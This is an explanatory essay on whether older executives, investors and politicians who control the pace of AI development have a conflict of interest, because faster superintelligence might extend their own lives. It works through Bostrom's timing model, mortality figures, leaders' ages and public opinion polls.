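# Conflicts of interest when older decision-makers set the pace of AI development

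## Who sets the pace of AI and why their age might matter

The pace of AI development is how soon companies build and release AI systems much more capable than today's. Company heads, investors, legislators and heads of government each control part of it. Some of these people, along with many researchers, expect the work to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

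People who expect superintelligence often hope that it will bring life extension, meaning medical treatment that adds many years of healthy life by slowing or reversing ageing. Many of them also fear that superintelligence will kill everyone. It is simplest to treat its arrival as a launch on a single date. Launch risk is the probability that the launch kills everyone. Discussions of timing usually assume that launch risk falls over time as safety researchers make progress.

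An 80-year-old will probably not live to see an AI launch that is delayed ten years to make it safer, while a 30-year-old probably will. The 80-year-old also has fewer years of ordinary life to lose if the launch goes wrong. Older executives, investors and politicians may therefore have a personal reason to hurry that younger ones lack, and may hurry at the expense of people who would be better off waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off between speed and safety in detail.

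If the suspicion is right, these decision-makers have a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest tends to distort their judgement about a duty they owe to others. The familiar cases involve money, such as a doctor who owns shares in the company whose drug she prescribes. Here the secondary interest would be in staying alive. Everybody has that interest to some degree, and it would be unusual to list it on a disclosure form.

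### The suspicion in four links

"Old leaders will rush AI to save themselves" sounds like one claim, but it contains four, and each depends on the one before it.

1. Older people have a survival stake: they stand to gain from an earlier launch because they might die before a later one.
2. The survival stake makes them want speed.
3. The wish for speed changes what they decide.
4. Their decisions wrong the people on whose behalf they decide.

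Old age does not always give a decision-maker a personal stake in faster AI, and a person with that stake may not want speed, push for it, or harm anyone by doing so. An 80-year-old senator who thinks useful treatments are thirty years away, even with superintelligence, has almost no survival stake. An investor who expects the treatments in time may still prefer delay because she cares more about the chance that a launch kills her grandchildren than about her own extra decades. A legislator may privately want speed but vote for strict rules because his voters want them. An executive who hurries for selfish reasons might pick the date that was also best for everyone else. It is then hard to say who was harmed, though some people would still object to the motive.

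A chain of four claims like this is weaker than it feels. For example, if each link has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). So a strong case for the survival stake does not establish the other three claims. Even if the chain breaks, leaders may still hurry for reasons that don't require a wish to live longer, such as profit, fear of a rival company or country, or a legacy motive, which is the wish to achieve or witness something before a life or career ends.

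Age is also only a stand-in for the chance of dying before a later launch, which is what matters in the first link. A 45-year-old with advanced cancer has a larger survival stake than a healthy 70-year-old. People attach the suspicion to age because birth dates are public and most medical records are not.

### Who can speed AI up or slow it down

On January 21, 2025, President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Three businessmen stood with him: Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, the Japanese investment group in charge of the financing; and Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, which builds and rents out data centres. Together, the four men represented the main groups that influence the pace of AI development, apart from legislators. Trump was 78, Ellison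 80, Son 67 and Altman 39.

Company heads have the most direct control over the pace of AI development. Altman and his counterparts decide how much computing power goes into the next training run (the long computation that produces a model), when the run starts, how long staff test the model, and when customers get it. They can also withhold a model altogether, but their freedom has limits. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Employees had raised concerns about his handling of AI safety, among other things. Other employees and the company's investors then pressed for his return, Satya Nadella of Microsoft mediated, and Altman was reinstated five days after his dismissal.

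That episode shows the influence investors have. They cannot formally order a laboratory to skip a test, but the laboratory needs their money. OpenAI lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025, and a company losing that much cannot train larger models for long without new capital. Investors can refuse to provide it or make it conditional on fast growth. Suppliers of computing power have similar influence. Jensen Huang's company, Nvidia, designs most of the chips on which AI companies train their models, and a developer that cannot get chips or data centres has to slow down, whatever its chief executive wants.

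Legislators can slow AI development by requiring outside testing before a release, or by making developers pay for the damage their models do, which makes a careless release more expensive. They can also speed it up by spending public money on research or overriding stricter state laws. A legislator who wants to slow AI down has to write a bill, find votes and defend it in public, while one who wants speed can often get it by letting someone else's bill die in committee. A bill that never comes to a vote leaves little evidence of anyone's reasons, which makes it harder to tell whether age played a part.

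Heads of government can act faster, through orders, export controls and public spending. In October 2023 President Joe Biden, then 80, signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump, then 78, revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That two presidents of nearly the same age made opposite decisions suggests that age alone is a poor guide to a leader's policy.

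### How old the company heads and investors are

In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he co-founded. He became the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the running of the laboratory. The change was part of a restructuring that followed model delays and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Sundar Pichai, who heads Alphabet, said the changes would speed up the company's work on AI (*Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, Free Press Journal, 2026). Hassabis still influences the pace of AI development, but has less direct control over it than before.

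These are the ages of some of the best-known decision-makers on December 5, 2026:

| Person | Position | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang | Chief AI officer, Meta | 29 |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 41 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | 42 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | 42 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 43 |
| Demis Hassabis | Chairman, Google DeepMind | 50 |
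| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Alphabet | 54 |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX and its AI division | 55 |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive, Microsoft | 59 |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | 63 |
| Masayoshi Son | Head of SoftBank | 69 |
| Xi Jinping | President of China | 73 |
| Donald Trump | President of the United States | 80 |
| Larry Ellison | Co-founder and chairman, Oracle | 82 |

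The leaders in the upper half of the table are younger than readers might expect. The average age of Americans old enough to vote is about 48.5, according to USAFacts' *Is Congress representative of the American people?* (2026), a summary of official statistics. Altman and Amodei, who run two of the three companies with the strongest models, are both several years younger than that, as are Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Wang.

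A delay would mean very different things for the people on this list. If the launch were pushed back to ten years from today, Altman would be 51 and Amodei 53, both still younger than Musk is now. Son would be 79, Trump 90 and Ellison 92.

### How old Congress is, before and after the 2026 elections

When the present Congress opened in January 2025, the average age was 63.9 in the Senate and 57.9 in the House of Representatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026) still gave averages of about 64 and 58 in August 2026, but these look like the opening figures carried forward. Sitting members have aged by nearly two years since the Congress opened, and younger replacements for members who died or resigned have offset only a little of this. NOTUS's *House Democrats Are Younger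 Than They Think They Are* points out that the successors to three House Democrats who died in 2025 have a combined age more than 75 years lower than their predecessors', but this reduces the average across 435 seats by only about two months. By December 2026 the averages are probably closer to 65 or 66 in the Senate and 59 or 60 in the House.

Nearly one in four members of Congress will not return after the elections of November 2026, the highest share in records that go back to 2013, according to an Associated Press count (ABC News, *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats*, 2026). Seven House Democrats lost their primaries, nearly all to younger challengers. *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* (Green and Hunter, 2026) reports that the Senate's incoming class is on track to be the largest since 1946 and the House's the largest since 1992. Some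 of the longest-serving members are leaving, including Nancy Pelosi, 86, Steny Hoyer, 87, and Mitch McConnell, 84.

All this will hardly make the Senate younger. Political Wire's *The Senate’s Average Age Barely Budges* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis which found that the senators of the new Congress will be, on average, less than a year younger than their predecessors were two years earlier. The official average was 63.9 then, so the average in January 2027 will be between 62.9 and 63.9. The newcomers include James Talarico of Texas, who is 37, and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who is 42, but the senators who stay have each grown two years older, which offsets most of the newcomers' effect on the average.

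The average age of the House in January 2027 will be roughly 57 to 58 if the 110 departing members are of average age and their successors average about 50, as newly elected representatives did two years ago. If nobody had left, the members of January 2025 would have averaged about 59.9 by then. The new average could be a year or so lower than this estimate, since many of those leaving are well over 70. Either way, the House will remain years older than the voting-age public, and the Senate more than a decade older.

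Ages within Congress vary widely, however. *How one freshman photo defines the new Congress* (McFall, 2026) describes a group of five incoming House members that includes Melat Kiros of Colorado, who is 29, and Paul LePage of Maine, who is 78. Kiros spoke at a protest against AI data centres in Denver in October, but one young member's protest is not evidence about young members in general.

Average ages also don't show who holds power inside Congress. The political scientist James Curry told Roll Call that members who stay longer gain more clout and are more likely to become committee chairs, which gives them a reason to keep running. Chairs decide which bills get a hearing, so the people best placed to advance or block an AI bill tend to be older than their colleagues. Until the new Congress meets, Chuck Grassley, 93, chairs the Senate committee that handles many bills on liability. Virginia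 Foxx, 83, chairs the House committee that sets the terms on which bills reach the floor. Hal Rogers, 88, leads a panel that controls more than $80 billion of annual spending, NOTUS reports. The Commerce Department, which administers the export controls on AI chips, gets its budget from that panel.

These three are Republicans and will lose their chairs in January because of the Democrats' victory. Democrats also consider seniority when choosing chairs, so the next chairs will probably also be older than the average member. Hakeem Jeffries, now 56, would be the youngest Democrat to become Speaker in more than a century, according to NOTUS, but he is older than Mike Johnson, the 54-year-old Republican he would replace.

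In a July CNN poll cited by Roll Call, nearly six in ten American adults called it a major problem that a quarter of Congress was over 70. Curry commented that voters say they do not want older members but tend to re-elect the ones they have.

### Which levers the suspicion fits

The heads of the leading AI companies are mostly in their forties and fifties, while the oldest people with real influence over the pace are investors and politicians. The suspicion that decision-makers hurry because of their age is therefore weakest for the people who directly decide when to train and release models. If Altman or Amodei moves quickly, fear of dying before a slightly later launch is unlikely to be the reason, because a delay of five or ten years would leave either man in middle age. That fear would be a more plausible motive only if the delay were much longer.

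Companies whose chief executives are in their early forties have been among the fastest to build and release powerful models, which counts against age as a general explanation for the speed of AI development. Whatever motivates these companies would presumably still do so if every investor over 65 sold their stake.

The suspicion fits investors better. Son and Ellison are old enough that ten years matters a great deal, and the companies that train the models depend on the kind of money and data centres that SoftBank and Oracle supply. But a chief executive still has to accept an investor's money and the schedule that comes with it, and a younger investor with little or no survival stake might demand the same schedule for the return.

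A survival stake would be harder to detect in politicians. They are old enough for the suspicion to apply, and the most senior are older still. But outside the presidency, their strongest power over AI is to slow it down, so a survival stake would show mainly in rules they failed to pass. Legislatures fail to pass rules for many reasons, and it would be very difficult to tell whether age was one of them. Some of the people in the table have spoken publicly about death and longevity, which is better evidence of what they want than their ages are.

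## How much an older person gains from faster AI

A person's survival stake in faster AI depends on how likely they are to die while waiting and how much safer the launch becomes in the meantime. Both can be estimated roughly, but for some people, small changes in the assumptions substantially change the estimated stake.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will probably die soon without surgery. The operation might kill him, but if it works he gains many healthy years. He can also wait for a more skilful surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while everyone now alive will die of something if superintelligence never arrives.

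His paper counts only the interests of people alive today. Excluding future people matters a great deal for what society ought to do, since a launch that kills everyone also prevents all future generations. It matters less here, because a survival stake concerns one living person's own prospects.

Bostrom assumes people today have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes they would have 1,400 years left after a successful launch. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and someone who kept that risk permanently would live on average for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400, years.

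If the only options were to launch today or never, launching would raise life expectancy whenever (1 − launch risk) × 1,400 exceeded 40, which is true of any launch risk below 97%. That limit is so high almost entirely because a successful launch is assumed to raise remaining life to 1,400 years. If it raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

In a second model, people can also delay the launch, and launch risk falls by a fixed fraction each year. The best delay is usually less than ten years. Much longer delays are best only when the risk starts very high and safety work reduces it at a moderate or slow rate. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, old or sick people should prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy people.

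The second model is not much use for comparing individuals, however, because it gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, the constant risk that produces an average of 40 more years of life. Real people start with a much lower risk, which rises as they age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. American men do not reach 2.5% until they are about 72, according to the latest official figures, in *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). The model therefore makes waiting look more dangerous than it is for most people alive. It is better to compare an older decision-maker with a younger one by redoing the calculation with each person's own risk.

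### The trade-off for one person

A person's mortality hazard is their chance of dying within the next year if AI changes nothing. Suppose that life after a successful launch is so much longer than ordinary life that a self-interested person cares only about reaching it. To reach it, they have to be alive on the launch date and the launch has to succeed:

chance of a long life = chance of being alive at launch × chance that the launch succeeds

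Waiting a year lowers the first factor by the mortality hazard. It raises the second, because launch risk falls during the year. If the chance of success goes from 80% to 82%, for example, it has risen by 2 ÷ 80, or 2.5% of its old value. Waiting another year therefore pays as long as:

yearly fall in launch risk ÷ chance that the launch succeeds > mortality hazard

Waiting also gives the person a year of ordinary life, but compared with 1,400 years, this adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the left-hand side.

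Suppose that launch risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year, to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The first year of waiting raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. An American man of 75 has a mortality hazard of 3.3%, so he loses more than he gains by waiting, and he prefers to launch now. Waiting becomes less attractive to him each year, because his hazard rises while the gain from waiting shrinks.

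A man of 45 has a hazard of only 0.35%. It doubles by the time he is 55, but the gain from waiting is still slightly larger at that point. The two cross in the following year, so he prefers to wait about eleven years, by which time launch risk is down to 6.3%. These are each man's chances of reaching a long life on the two dates:

| | Launch now | Launch in 11 years |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 75 | 80% | 49% |
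| Man of 45 | 80% | 89% |

The two men's interests conflict, and the older man has more at stake. He loses 31 percentage points if the younger man chooses the launch date, while the younger man loses 9 points if the launch happens now.

Whether they disagree depends on how dangerous they think the launch is. If launch risk is below about 3%, both men want to launch now. If it is above about 25%, both want to wait, although the older man wants a shorter wait. At a launch risk of 50%, he would wait about four years. They disagree about launching today only when the risk is between 3% and 25%, and the 20% in the example is close to the upper limit. Two men of 75 can therefore want different things because their estimates of launch risk differ modestly.

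If safety work cut launch risk by a fifth each year instead of a tenth, the first year of waiting would gain 5%, and the 75-year-old man would wait about two years.

### If treatment is slow or life is not so long

The example assumes that life extension is available on the day of the launch. In practice, researchers would have to develop treatments, test them on patients and produce them in quantity, and the treatments would then have to reach the person. Superintelligence might shorten this process, but it is hard to say by how much.

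Suppose the treatment arrives ten years after the launch. Only 58% of American men of 75 live to 85, so even an immediate launch would give the older man about a 46% chance of a long life instead of 80%. He has less to gain overall, but he has more reason to hurry. Any delay to the launch extends his wait past 85, when his risk of dying is higher, so each further year removes about 9% of whatever chance he has left.

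The length of the extra life matters too. If the treatment gave the man of 75 another 20 years instead of more than a thousand, an ordinary year would no longer be negligible by comparison, and a launch in about two years would be best for him. The choice of launch date would also make little difference to how well he does. He would want an immediate launch only if he expected something much more radical than a cure for cancer or heart disease.

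He also has to want those years and care about them now. Many people value distant benefits less than near ones. If the man of 75 discounts the future by 3% a year, the middle of the three rates that Bostrom tries, 1,400 years of life are worth only about as much to him as 33 years without discounting. He is then almost exactly indifferent between launching now and launching in a year. If he also expects life after the launch to be twice as good as life today, he again prefers an immediate launch, because delay would postpone that better life.

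Even without discounting, people may care less about the later centuries, because most seem to value the years they already expect more than extra years added at the end. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, though on average they would live just as long. When he builds this kind of caution into his models, the best launch dates move later.

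Bostrom doubts the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that more years add little. He suspects that people who hold it are thinking of old age as it is now, with its illness and loneliness, and not of restored youth. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is decent evidence that very old people value the time they have, but much weaker evidence about whether they would want several more centuries, let alone risk everyone's life to get them.

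### Children, grandchildren and other reasons to wait

In the example, the 75-year-old cares only about himself. If the 45-year-old were his son, and he cared about his son's chance of a long life as much as his own, he would do best to wait about two years, because his son's low hazard brings the average of their hazards below the gain from waiting. With more children or grandchildren, he would do best to wait even longer.

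Bostrom thinks such ties might roughly cancel out across a whole population, since younger people also want their parents and grandparents to live. That may be right, but the same reasoning does not apply well to an individual decision-maker of 75, whose close relatives are mostly younger than he is.

In a footnote, Bostrom gives several reasons, including family, why people's stated preferences may not follow their self-interest. People may disagree about how risky superintelligence is or how good life would be afterwards. They may care about future generations. Some may want to speed up AI development for glory, profit or influence. People can also misjudge their own interests, or say what they think others want to hear.

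Given this footnote, the model shows only which launch date would suit a purely self-interested person with certain beliefs.

### Why the very frail may gain little

Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the "launch now" option considered so far isn't available. A real decision-maker is choosing between a somewhat earlier and a somewhat later launch, and treatment would come some time after either.

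Suppose that treatment will arrive in ten years and that faster AI development would bring it in nine. On the American figures, and leaving launch risk aside for now, the faster pace would raise a man's chance of living to see the treatment from 95.3% to 95.9% at age 45, from 58% to 63% at 75, and from 6% to 9% at 90.

The man of 75 gains about 5 percentage points, the man of 90 only 3, and the man of 45 less than 1. The gain in survival is therefore largest for people who are quite likely to die during the wait but still have a fair chance of living through it, rather than for the oldest. Someone with terminal cancer and six months to live gains almost nothing from a nine-year schedule instead of a ten-year one.

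Faster AI development would probably not save a very frail person, such as a man of 90 who can expect to live about four more years. It would therefore be odd to assume that he has the most to gain merely because he is the oldest. He may still want speed, because he has little ordinary life to lose if a launch goes wrong and may think a small chance of being saved is better than none.

### The longer lives of politicians and the rich

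National life tables describe the average person, but the people who influence the pace of AI development are far from average. *The comparative mortality of an elite group in the long run* (Clarke, Tran-Duy and colleagues, 2022) followed 57,561 politicians in 11 countries from the day they took office and compared the number who died each year with the number expected among members of the public of the same age, sex and country. In the most recent years, American politicians died at 0.56 times the expected rate, Italian politicians at 0.45 times and Swiss politicians at 0.84 times.

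If that American ratio holds at 75, a male politician of that age has an annual mortality risk of about 1.8% instead of 3.3%. Waiting a year gains 2.5% in the worked example, so he would now prefer to wait about two years. The age at which a man starts to prefer an immediate launch rises from about 72 to about 79.

The ratio may somewhat overstate politicians' health advantage. The researchers relied on public records, which may have missed some deaths, although the advantage remained when they limited how long they followed each person. The ratio is also an average over politicians of all ages, and the advantage at 75 may be smaller.

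Very rich men have a similar advantage. *A Century of Super–Rich Longevity* (Bridgman, 2025) traced the lifespans of people on lists of the richest Americans. It estimated that men on the 1985 Forbes 400 who had reached 40 could expect to live to 85.0, compared with 77.5 for white American men in general. This advantage is fairly recent, since men on the 1900 list could expect to die nearly two years earlier than other white men. If being very rich now amounts to being seven or eight years younger, a very rich man of 75 has a hazard of slightly under 2%, close to the estimate for politicians.

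Larger studies also find that richer people live longer, but they compare the rich with the poor, which exaggerates how much longer the rich live than the average person. *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy* (Chetty, Stepner and colleagues, 2016) found a gap of 14.6 years between the richest and poorest 1% of American men. *Association between wealth and mortality in the United States and Europe* (Machado, Kyriopoulos and colleagues, 2025) followed 73,838 people aged 50 to 85 and found that the wealthiest quarter had a 40% lower death rate than the poorest quarter, after adjusting for smoking, education and existing illness. The gap was wider in the United States than in Europe.

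Running a company may offset a small part of the roughly seven years of life that wealth seems to add. Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues estimate in *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death* that a severe downturn in a chief executive's industry shortens the executive's life by 1.1 years.

Older decision-makers tend to outlive other people their age, so most of them have less to gain in survival from faster AI, but they still gain something. If treatment arrived in nine years instead of ten, the 75-year-old politician's chance of being alive for it would rise by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 5 for an ordinary man his age. At 90, a healthier man could gain more than an ordinary one, because he has a better chance of surviving until the treatment arrives. Rich and powerful people would presumably also be among the first to get it, so they may gain more from a fast launch than their death rates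 alone suggest.

### The financial stake

The prospect of profit may give executives and investors a much more familiar reason to hurry. A company that releases a better model before its rivals can win their customers and raise money on better terms. Investors generally prefer a return in three years to the same return in ten. Bostrom mentions that people who take part directly in a successful launch might gain outsized "profits and glory", but leaves these gains out of his analysis.

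A financial stake can pay off long before anyone develops life extension, whether the investor is 35 or 80. An investor gains extra years of life only if the launch succeeds, the treatment works, and they live long enough to receive it. For most investors who want faster AI, money is therefore the simpler explanation.

The two stakes are easier to separate in younger people. An immediate launch might make a 45-year-old executive richer, but with the hazard and launch risk of the worked example, it would lower his chance of a long life.

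The two stakes are much harder to tell apart in an investor of 80, because both are reasons to want an earlier launch. An investor who cared only about living longer would be pleased to see a competitor launch first, provided the launch was equally safe, and might even help the competitor at a loss, while one who cared only about money would try to stop it. But investors rarely face such a clear choice in public. They usually put money into a company and press it to grow quickly, which an investor with either motive would do.

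## Whether older people and AI leaders want speed in order to live longer

If the prospect of living longer shaped people's views on AI, older people should favor fast development more than young people do, or at least worry less about its pace. There are too few AI leaders to test this on, and most say little about their private wishes, but pollsters have asked thousands of ordinary people about the pace of AI and recorded their ages.

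### What older people think of the pace of AI

Most Americans of every age think AI is moving too fast. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, between 61% and 65% of each age group said that AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Only 2% of all adults thought it was advancing too slowly (Gottfried and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Even if all of them were over 65, which is very unlikely, they would make up only about a tenth of that age group.

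Other polls do find a gap between old and young, but not all in the same direction. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 79% of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. A Fox News poll of registered voters in January also found more worry among the old. But in the most recent poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which gives no figures by age. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of the 2,140 adults interviewed for that poll in late September said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow".

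One possible reason for the disagreement is that younger people have recently become more negative about AI. Gallup found that in 2026, 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. This was the largest rise of any age group.

The same change appears in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), a survey that asks a new group of 11 Americans each day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". Between April 2024 and May 2026, 8,551 people answered on a scale from −3 to +3. Support was 0.04 points higher for each extra decade of age. At that rate, a 75-year-old would be only 0.2 points more supportive than a 25-year-old, while men were 0.67 points more supportive than women.

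The gap changed a lot over the two years this average covers, and Jones finds that older people became the more supportive group only late in the period. His estimates imply, very roughly, that the 75-year-old was slightly less favourable than the 25-year-old at the start and about 0.7 points more favourable by the end. Nearly all of this change came from the young. Support fell by around half a point a year among 25-year-olds and hardly at all among 75-year-olds. The estimate for 75-year-olds is shaky, since only 412 respondents were 65 or over, and all of them had signed up to take paid surveys online.

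Some recent evidence suggests that older Americans view AI more favourably than younger ones, but this doesn't seem to reflect a growing wish among older people for faster development. Worry about work is a simpler explanation, since retired people have no job to lose. YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on, and that older people worried about this less.

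### Regulation and superhuman AI

Older people are also more likely to want AI regulated. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Compared with those aged 18 to 34, people aged 35 to 49 rated their agreement 0.18 points higher, those aged 50 to 64 rated it 0.45 points higher, and those aged 65 and over rated it 0.60 points higher. These figures are adjusted for education, income, knowledge of AI, how risky people think AI is, and other factors. In the United States, Fox News found that 84% of voters aged 65 and over called regulating AI urgent, compared with 69% of those under 30.

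These numbers don't show that people want slower AI, because someone can want strict rules on privacy and faked videos and still hope that AI cures Alzheimer's disease next year. Lundgren and Tallberg asked another question that comes closer to the trade-off between speed and safety. They showed people pairs of proposed regulations, some meant to protect the public from AI and others meant to strengthen innovation. A proposal's chance of being chosen was 12 percentage points higher if it aimed at safety. But on this question they compared groups by attitudes and social position rather than age.

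In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 Americans about "superhuman AI", which it described as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. It ran the poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64% wanted such AI either never built or built only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. People of 55 and over made up 45% of that group and are about 38% of American adults, so roughly three-quarters of them must have held this view, compared with under 60% of younger adults. Another 16% wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and that group was younger than the population as a whole.

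Of respondents aged 55 and over, 70% expected somebody to build superhuman AI, compared with 64% of younger adults, so the older group was not dismissing it as science fiction. The institute that paid for the poll wants the public to be cautious, and the wording may have encouraged that, but it's hard to see why this would have affected older people more than younger ones.

Older people were already more cautious about AI than younger people well before ChatGPT. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, in which older people were less supportive of developing AI. Respondents also rated how important it was for governments and companies to manage each of 13 problems, from data privacy to critical failures of AI systems. About 85% of people over 73 called the problems very important, compared with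 40% of those under 38.

Overall, older people are no more in favor of fast AI development than younger people are. They want more caution than younger people do on superhuman AI, where the suspicion that they want speed in order to live longer ought to apply most strongly.

### Why the polls are a weak test

These results are evidence against the idea that old age by itself makes people want faster AI development. They are much weaker evidence about people who expect AI to save their lives, because few older respondents seem to expect this.

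In the Pew survey, only 17% of people aged 65 and over thought AI would have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, the lowest share of any age group. Another 28% expected a negative effect and 29% were not sure, presumably in some cases because they doubted they would live that long. People who expect nothing good from AI have no reason to hurry it, however likely they are to die soon, but most executives and investors in the field expect a great deal from it.

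A proper test of the suspicion would have to compare older and younger people who believe that superintelligence is coming and will extend lives. None of these surveys does that. It would also help to tell respondents what the delay was for, because "too fast" could mean too fast for schools, the job market or human survival, and an older person might answer differently in each case.

Other results from Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that leaders may not think like the public. They compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group still preferred safety to innovation, but by a margin 8.5 percentage points smaller than the second group's. They were ordinary well-off people, not billionaires, but the founders and investors who influence the pace of AI development are more like them than like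 the average voter. If leaders are less cautious than the public, their social position may explain more of the difference than their age does.

The other result fits the suspicion better. People who expected AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than those who expected to benefit, and the suspicion depends on this kind of link between personal stakes and policy preferences. However, the survey asked about AI at work, in policing and in war, not about ageing. A general dislike of AI could also have produced both answers.

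### Who wants to live much longer

A survival stake gives a person a reason to want speed only if they also want the extra years, and many people say they do not. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Only 38% said they would and 56% said they would not, though 68% thought that most other people would. The typical ideal lifespan was 90 years, about eleven years more than American life expectancy at the time.

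In 2021, Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey's *Who wants to live forever?* asked 911 younger and older Americans whether they would take a treatment that let them live indefinitely. About a third of the young adults and a third of those in early old age said yes. In the oldest group, about a quarter said yes and more than half said no. That group had only 46 people, so its true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, these results don't suggest that people want life extension more as they get closer to death.

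More people favor curing diseases than ending death. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to build AI that matches human experts. Only 58% called "ending disease, aging, and death" a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22% called it a bad one. The questions concerned different kinds of AI, and people were warier of superhuman AI in general, so the gap overstates how much they dislike the idea of ending death.

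These survey questions were hypothetical, so the answers may not predict what people would do if offered a real treatment. Some respondents may also have pictured old age as it is now rather than restored youth. Still, the suspicion usually assumes that any old person would take the chance to live longer, and a majority of people surveyed said they wouldn't.

AI leaders may be unusual in this respect too. The evidence of what they want includes what they have said about death, what they have spent on longevity, and what they have said about either in connection with the pace of AI. Only the last is direct evidence of whether they want faster AI development in order to live longer.

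### What leaders have said about death

Larry Ellison told his biographer Mike Wilson that death had never made any sense to him. Wilson's book came out in 1997, when Ellison was in his early fifties and superintelligence was a topic for science fiction, so neither old age nor AI prompted the remark. People often repeat it now that Ellison is 82 and his company builds data centres for OpenAI.

Some much younger leaders have made statements at least as striking. In 2018 Sam Altman, then 32, joined the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that aimed to preserve people's brains so that later technology could recover their memories. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. In November 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who is in his late thirties, spoke of death becoming a choice. Both men are far younger than the age at which a self-interested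 person in the worked example starts to prefer an immediate launch.

In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing longevity. Putin's interpreter said repeated organ transplants might let people grow younger and even become immortal. Xi replied that some people predicted lifespans of 150 this century. Because the two leaders did not expect the public to be listening, the exchange is better evidence of a real interest in living longer than most prepared statements. However, neither of them mentioned AI.

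In a 2022 interview, Elon Musk argued against trying to make people live for a very long time, saying that most people never change their minds and that society would stagnate if they didn't die. Musk also runs one of the companies racing to build more capable models, so if he meant what he said, he is an example of someone who moves fast without much interest in life extension.

### Money put into longevity

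Spending is stronger evidence than talk that an AI leader wants people to live longer. In 2023 *MIT Technology Review* revealed that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to healthy human life. He made the investment in his late thirties, and said that it and an even larger one in a nuclear fusion company had taken nearly all his available money. OpenAI has since worked with Retro on a model that designs proteins.

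Ellison started funding research on ageing in the 1990s through a foundation that gave scientists several hundred million dollars. In 2013, when he was 69, the foundation announced that it would stop making new grants for this research. This suggests that he did not grow more desperate for a cure as he aged, although he may simply have lost patience with slow academic science.

Other technology founders also began backing ageing research young. Larry Page was 40 when Google set up Calico, a company that studies ageing, in 2013. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was 38 when he co-founded NewLimit, which tries to make old cells behave like young ones. Ageing research takes decades, so anyone who hopes to benefit from it has good reason to start funding it in middle age.

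An investment in longevity does not show that the investor wants faster AI, and it could even make them more patient. If a company like Retro succeeded without superintelligence, its customers would be less likely to die in any given year, so they would lose less by waiting for superintelligence to be launched safely. A rich person who wanted to live longer but feared superintelligence would have good reason to spend money on biotechnology now. Investors may also simply expect a profit, since a drug that slowed ageing would have billions of customers.

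This kind of evidence therefore shows that several people with influence over AI care about living longer, or at least expect to profit from longer lifespans. For that to make them want faster AI development, they would also have to believe that AI is the quickest route to the treatment and that hurrying is worth the risk.

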